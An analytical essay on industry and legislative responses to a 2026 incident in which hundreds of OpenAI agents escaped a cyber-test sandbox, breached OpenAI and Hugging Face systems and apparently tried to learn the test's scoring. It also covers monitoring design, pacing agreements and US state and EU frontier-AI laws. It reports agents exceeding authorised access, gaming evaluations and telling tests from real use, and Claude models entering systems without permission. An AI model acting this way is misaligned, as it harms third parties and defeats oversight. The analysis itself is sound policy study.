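In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had lowered their safeguards to measure their full abilities. A large group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the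 attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. It was a near miss only if it could have done great harm under slightly different conditions. The agents were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if events had gone differently, though their successors might be. The Davis-Besse reactor, by contrast, might have melted down in 1977 if an operator had not closed a valve.

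On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents, with a similar disregard for what its developers wanted, could have caused catastrophic damage. Because AI was improving so quickly, he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, one of the measures of catastrophe in Anthropic's 2023 framework. The attack therefore counts as a near miss only if one accepts a forecast about future models.

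A sceptic could object that Amodei assumes later models will be more capable but no better behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers some evidence for this. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the cyberattack test and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing to release, never attempted one. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the incident.

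These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and the next failure may look different. The Next Web counted at least three times in three weeks that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, so the July attack was not an isolated accident.

Developers could therefore see the attack as a disaster that had almost happened or as a test with the safeguards turned down. Tinsley and colleagues found these two kinds of reading in their research on near misses. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier developer should "act as if" it had happened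 to them.

Anthropic had its own reasons to be less confident by then. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases, all disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed an incident too.

### Whether the companies now shared a fate

After Three Mile Island, utility executives saw that an accident at one company could hurt them all, because the public had turned against nuclear reactors no matter who owned them. Amodei had to ask AI companies to behave as if something similar were true of them. The attack on Hugging Face did not turn investors against AI companies in general, and Anthropic sold shares to the public four months later. Lawyers who brought a class action over the attack sued OpenAI, and its competitors did not have to pay.

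The political consequences came closer to falling on all the companies together. An article posted by the office of Democratic Rep. Lieu of California (2026) described lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In September the White House asked six companies to ensure their models did not break into other systems, although Mascellino mentions such disclosures from only three of them.

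The attack did too little damage to threaten the whole industry by itself. Forecasts of AI catastrophe had circulated for years without leading developers to treat a competitor's mistake as their own. By combining the attack with the forecasts, Amodei could argue that a small failure at OpenAI was an early form of a disaster that would harm everyone. The resulting bond between developers is weaker than the one between the utilities, because a company that doubts the forecasts can go back to treating the attack as OpenAI's problem.

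### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited, more secure code execution fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Developers rely on this stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, to produce capable agents.

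Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which the company had never applied to a model before. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

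The company held back its largest planned RL run for more than two weeks. It used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

A spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) said Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the attack and then because OpenAI took extra time on safety. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but initially limit its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was among the most capable models available to the public.

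OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing expense. Before July, OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

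OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is much less than a fifth of the company's total: if monitored work used a quarter of it, to take a made-up figure, monitoring would use another 5 per cent. But unlike a two-week halt, monitoring continues for as long as the rule lasts, and a competitor without such a rule can use the same amount of computing power to train its next model. OpenAI also said that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not publish a dollar figure.

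Most of this money went to fixing weaknesses that the attack had exposed. OpenAI's engineers had a specific cause to correct, as the nuclear industry did with the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island. Better isolation and monitoring also allowed the company to resume training, so the incident led to a short halt and lasting repairs.

### Agreement on pacing

Axios reported that by mid-August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and joined a letter called Pacing the Frontier, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor. Amodei's essay followed three days later, and other AI leaders endorsed pacing the same day.

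Amodei said he supported slowing down now but had thought it made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

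Under his plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with some.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists, from organisations such as METR, who have much the same access as employees. They check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. A developer loses little revenue by admitting evaluators, but it risks embarrassment and leaks.

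The arrangement could also help with a problem Fudenberg and Koh identified, where pacing collapses because a firm can hide its progress. The evaluators Anthropic admits can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic is keeping to an agreement, but Anthropic doesn't get the same reassurance unless OpenAI admits evaluators too.

An executive can endorse industry-wide pacing and give up nothing until the companies agree on terms. Coordinated pacing is appealing partly because no developer would fall behind its competitors if all of them slowed down equally. Amodei wrote that it would allow safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

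Agreeing on terms has been harder. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had presented three proposals under discussion in the industry to OpenAI's employees, and predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. The developers would need to decide how capable a model must be before a limit applies. Some forms of coordination also raise legal problems, so Amodei wanted government support for them. OpenAI proposed combining collective action with government measures that change companies' incentives. The talks on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI dealt with easier subjects, which the companies could settle without any of them slowing down.

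### The White House agreement

On 29 September President Trump met technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed an agreement on AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Mascellino and Basu, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly two names for one agreement. All three accounts list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and describe a four-part plan that Trump called "morally binding". On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may explain the second name.

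The accord asks each company that trains frontier models to have four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

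A company could follow every part of the accord without delaying a model. Duball found no announced means of enforcing it and described it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposed. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left some questions unanswered.

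A moral obligation can influence a company if others can see whether the company meets it. INPO's grades, for example, let chief executives see how their rivals are doing. Mascellino writes that the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so other companies may never hear about a bad result.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay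 if necessary.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the start date moved from November to January. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security. It planned to set up tightly restricted computing clusters, clean its training data and replace some outside software with its own. It continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

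Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This gives its staff time to study the new model first. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and proposed a legal one of 60 to 90 days for every developer.

The voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of what he would require by law. A company that waits alone gives its competitors two weeks to use their own best models, whereas a law would hold every company back equally. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a similar gap between what players proposed for the whole group and what they then contributed.

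| Step | When | Length or size | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards | May 2025 | Extra computing power and security | Could not rule out help with weapons | Released the model the same day |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | April 2026 | Lost sales to most customers | Its ability to find and exploit security flaws | Sold a later model widely, with safeguards |
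| OpenAI halts RL on models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI holds its largest RL run | Until 28 August 2026 | More than two weeks | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | Restarted the run |
| OpenAI expands monitoring | By August 2026 | About 20% of the computing power it monitors | To detect dangerous behaviour and stop it | Continuing expense |
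| OpenAI delays Astra | August and September 2026 | An unstated number of weeks | The July attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Released it later |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November 2026 | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Planned to start in January |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting period | November 2026 | 14 days for each frontier model | To study a model before it helps build the next | Called it an experiment |

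### How much the delays cost

Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Basu, citing a Reuters report, writes that the company used its prospectus to set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and to warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The listing gave Anthropic more money to survive a pause, which its first framework had promised to plan for. But it also made a delay harder by giving the company public shareholders, who can sell if a competitor pulls ahead. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November, so it probably decided to delay around the time of the listing. Investors learned of the delay from Amodei's essay only after trading had begun, when their reaction could no longer affect the sale.

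In August, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the six weeks, so it did not lose that amount. It gave up the additional revenue the new model would have earned and any customers who moved to a rival. Nobody has published an estimate of either.

OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing. In September, two months after the attack, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

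Lost time probably matters more than these sums. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead.

At the nearly doubled pace that METR calculated, a company that makes no progress for six weeks gives up about as much progress as it would once have made in twelve. But if it works normally for the other 46 weeks of the year, it still makes about as much progress that year as it would once have made in 90 weeks. A delay can therefore be a large sacrifice for the company and still leave AI advancing much faster than before.

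### Objections to pacing

Some critics thought the companies had done far too little, including the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while also racing to the top on safety, and that it encourages competitors to join both races. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so joining both races looks like a bad bargain.

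Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that. He could answer that one company stopping alone cannot give the whole industry an extra year, and he presented the delay as a first step. The company's decision in January will reveal more if the security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a better model.

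David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, made the opposite complaint. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped for its own benefit. In August 2026, Kahn reported, he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

The law Amodei proposed would let government agencies block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities, including Anthropic's. He also argued that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company could accept a short delay to help bring about a law that hurt its rivals more, but if it mainly wanted protection, it would be more likely to ask that compliance shield it from lawsuits and that states be barred from passing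 stricter rules.

The remaining objection is that slowing down American developers would help China catch up. Amodei also wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety, and he believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees.

A six-week delay at Anthropic makes little difference to the contest with China while OpenAI and Google carry on. The objection is stronger against a limit on every American developer. Whether it holds then depends on how well the chip restrictions work and whether anyone can check that China is keeping an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that such checking is a challenge.

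### Separating the causes

The incident best explains the two-week halt at OpenAI, which the company linked directly to the attack. Basu and Duball both cite a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the White House meeting, that OpenAI's executives had disregarded internal security warnings months before July. As with Carlyle Michelson's analysis before Three Mile Island, people inside the organisation had a forecast, but their leaders apparently acted only after something went wrong.

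Forecasts more plausibly explain the earlier precautions and part of Astra's delay. Anthropic applied ASL-3 and restricted Mythos before the attack. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a framework threshold it had written before the attack and tests on a model that was not involved in the attack. But OpenAI judged those tests within weeks of the attack, when everyone involved was alert to the danger, and it might have interpreted the results more leniently in a calmer month.

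OpenAI's incident, the attack on Hugging Face, probably influenced Anthropic's six-week delay indirectly, even if nothing had gone wrong with the security of Anthropic's own models. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, which makes it look like the clearest case of a developer giving something up because of a forecast. But in September he had named the attack as one of the two things that convinced him AI needed pacing. The other was the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself.

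Fear of legislation probably had some influence too, though it is hard to say how much. Lawmakers were working to introduce the kill-switch bill in August, and companies that signed the White House accord could cite it as proof that new laws were unnecessary. The threat was not very strong at the time, because Trump opposed new rules and Congress could not agree on any. By late November, Lotz reported, calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. This motive fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei was asking for a law and said the company's voluntary steps demonstrated his belief in its principles.

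Many of the same measures were good for business. Model weights are a developer's most valuable property, so it has a commercial reason to protect them. Companies that buy AI agents do not want them breaking into other people's computers, and another attack could bring more lawsuits. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". A firm unconcerned about catastrophe might therefore have paid for much of the security work, though it would have had less reason to delay its next model by six weeks.

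Comparing the months before and after July does not show how much the attack mattered. Developers gave up more after it, but by then their models were also more capable and their frameworks required more of them. OpenAI might have held back its largest run in August even if its agents had never escaped. Every frontier developer knew about the attack, so no company's behaviour shows what the forecasts would have achieved alone. Records of what executives discussed before each decision would help, but outsiders have seen very few. An exception is the OpenAI emails that reached the *New York Times*, which suggest that warnings alone had not been enough.

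## Laws passed on the strength of forecasts

A law can slow every developer at once, so forecasts that cannot sustain voluntary restraint might still matter if they persuade legislators. Amodei was asking for such a law in November 2026, and Karnofsky has said that one aim of the safety frameworks was to try out practices that governments could later require. California, New York and Illinois have made several of those practices legal requirements. All three legislatures acted before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

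### Acting on a problem that has not happened

In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), the political scientist Rob DeLeo examined how the US government dealt with the risks of nanotechnology, pandemic flu and global warming. He calls these "anticipatory problems", meaning problems that people worry about now because they expect them to do harm, perhaps catastrophic harm, in the future.

Governments usually spend far more on relief after a disaster than on preparing for one, as DeLeo explained in Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster*. Officials hesitate to spend scarce money on a problem that may never arise when they already have plenty of others. They also struggle to show that preparation worked. For example, the United States planned for a bird flu pandemic that never came, so nobody found out how good the plans were.

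Congress has passed laws to prepare for a pandemic before it happened. *Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017) compares small bird flu outbreaks in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 with two sudden crises, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. The sudden crises got attention at once but led to few new national laws, because nobody had time to work out solutions and gather support. Bird flu cases accumulated slowly, and Congress passed several preparedness laws. One put the health department in charge of the federal response to health emergencies, and another protected makers of pandemic flu vaccines from lawsuits.

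DeLeo's finding is encouraging for people who want to legislate before an AI disaster, but bird flu was an easier case. It had already killed people abroad, and few politicians dispute death counts. DeLeo warns that opponents of climate policy readily attack measures of global warming, and AI developers' tests are at least as open to dispute. Slow warnings also often fail, as when Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s.

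According to the theory DeLeo uses, a new law becomes possible when a problem has attention, a solution has been worked out and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Safety frameworks gave legislators a solution they could copy. The politics were more favourable in some states than at the federal level.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which asked far more of developers than the laws that followed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down before they began training it. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical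 harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required outside auditors to check compliance every year.

If a violation did harm or threatened public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop.

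Brice (2024) reports in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was being used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

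Newsom had therefore accepted the principle of acting on a forecast. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener. It applies to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't have been his only objection to the first bill. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

### SB 53 and the duty to keep one's own promises

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 drew on the report they published in June 2025. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "light-touch approach" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The committee wanted to add annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require any.

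SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, though not all reported enough. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's account, because legislators made this existing practice compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

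Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and must not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

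Under SB 53, a company still decides where to set its thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. It can also change those decisions, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue that August, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine this small would hardly influence a decision to delay a valuable model, although a public lawsuit might. The law also gives the state no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

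Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making demanding ones. A developer can now face a penalty for breaking a promise to pause, but it has much less to fear if it promised only to "consider" pausing. The Canadian chemical companies' lawyers had a similar worry. A minimum standard would reduce the problem, but SB 53 does not set one.

### New York and Illinois follow California

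New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill let the state seek penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

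Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law "closely tracks" California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. They must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

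Illinois went a little further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent safety audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a version of the auditor's report. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The fines match New York's.

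Illinois also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement covers details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the company does not have to show that a model is safe to file it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

An auditor can tell the public whether a company kept its commitments, which no one could do for the early frameworks. But Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law, said a company could follow every step of its framework and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Wisor wanted outsiders to eventually judge whether a model was ready for release.

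Illinois legislators relied on more than forecasts. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state House, said the harms were not theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a water utility. Both were far smaller than the disasters the law is mainly about, but they may have made those disasters easier to imagine. The bill passed the House unanimously, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their support suggests that the companies did not expect the law to burden them much, or that they preferred it to conflicting rules in different states.

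### Stronger powers in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models dates from July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are compulsory. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must show this in another way.

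Signatories must have a safety framework before they put a model on the market. They have to divide dangerous capabilities into tiers, including at least one that current models have not reached, and forecast when they might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $65 billion could be fined nearly $2 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, after the July attack, but the EU had adopted them in 2024. They apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company is still training in America.

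China can also keep a model off the market. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public any generative AI that could influence opinion. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. In 2025, however, the government listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan.

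| Law | Adopted | Framework practices it makes compulsory | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, risk tests, safeguards and audits | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk; court orders |
| EU AI Act and code | Act 2024, code July 2025 | Framework, risk tests and incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
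| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No ban on dangerous models |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Much the same, plus annual audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for failing to file a disclosure statement |

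### Whether the laws could catch a near miss

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition covers events that have already killed or injured someone or caused a catastrophe, which the attack had not. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour qualified.

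SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly, to include a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report one. The EU code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that also seems closer to what happened in July.

A narrow definition saves officials from reading about trivial faults. But it is an odd choice for a law meant to prevent a disaster, because near misses are the events most likely to warn of one. Illinois adopted the same definition.

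### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress has not followed the states, and the Trump administration has tried to weaken their laws. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 suggested several ways to attack laws like New York's, including challenges by the Federal Trade Commission. The aim is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Zhang and colleagues point out that preemption generally requires an act of Congress, so the order could not repeal the state laws by itself.

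In June 2026, a White House order set up voluntary checks before release, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. That month, OpenAI also published a plan for a federal law that would adopt the states' main requirements and then override the state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines this plan clause by clause.

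OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted Congress to act on a forecast. OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a company could release it anyway if the evaluation missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

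Khan worries most that developers would go through a period with neither the old state rules nor a working federal replacement. Congress could override state laws in a single vote, while the federal centre might need years to develop tests and hire staff.

The proposed kill-switch bill and the voluntary White House accord followed the July attack, but neither ended the deadlock. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and by the end of November 2026 Congress had passed neither a general safety law for frontier AI nor a law overriding state laws.

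So far, forecasts have led to more American law than the first serious incident has. This fits DeLeo's finding that sudden crises leave little time to prepare legislation, but four months is too short a period to judge from. The attack also did little damage, and Congress might have acted quickly after a worse accident.

### Waiting for harm or acting early

People who would rather wait for evidence of harm can point out that much of the risk is still hard to measure. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Khan, who does not oppose regulation, notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself. Cyber incidents are more familiar, yet four years after Congress passed a reporting law in 2022, officials had not settled which incidents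 companies must report.

If a legislature required a particular test now, companies might have to spend years on the wrong one. A law written after an accident could at least address a known failure and might have broader support.

But the evidence may not improve while legislators wait. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Clear evidence might then come only from the harm itself. Legislators who had waited would have to write rules in a crisis, which DeLeo found is when governments have the least time to do it well.

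Disclosure laws are a sensible response to this uncertainty. Companies will have wasted some staff time on reports if the forecasts are wrong, but if they are right, the reports could help officials justify stricter rules before a catastrophe. The laws' value depends on what companies must report and who can read it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. Disclosure laws also provide little protection if the danger arrives before anyone uses the reports to strengthen the rules.

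Laws passed on the strength of forecasts leave officials better prepared to respond to an accident. New York's amended law gives its financial regulator broad power to write rules for frontier developers. After an accident, the regulator could tighten those rules without waiting for the legislature to create a new system, unless Congress had overridden the state's law by then.
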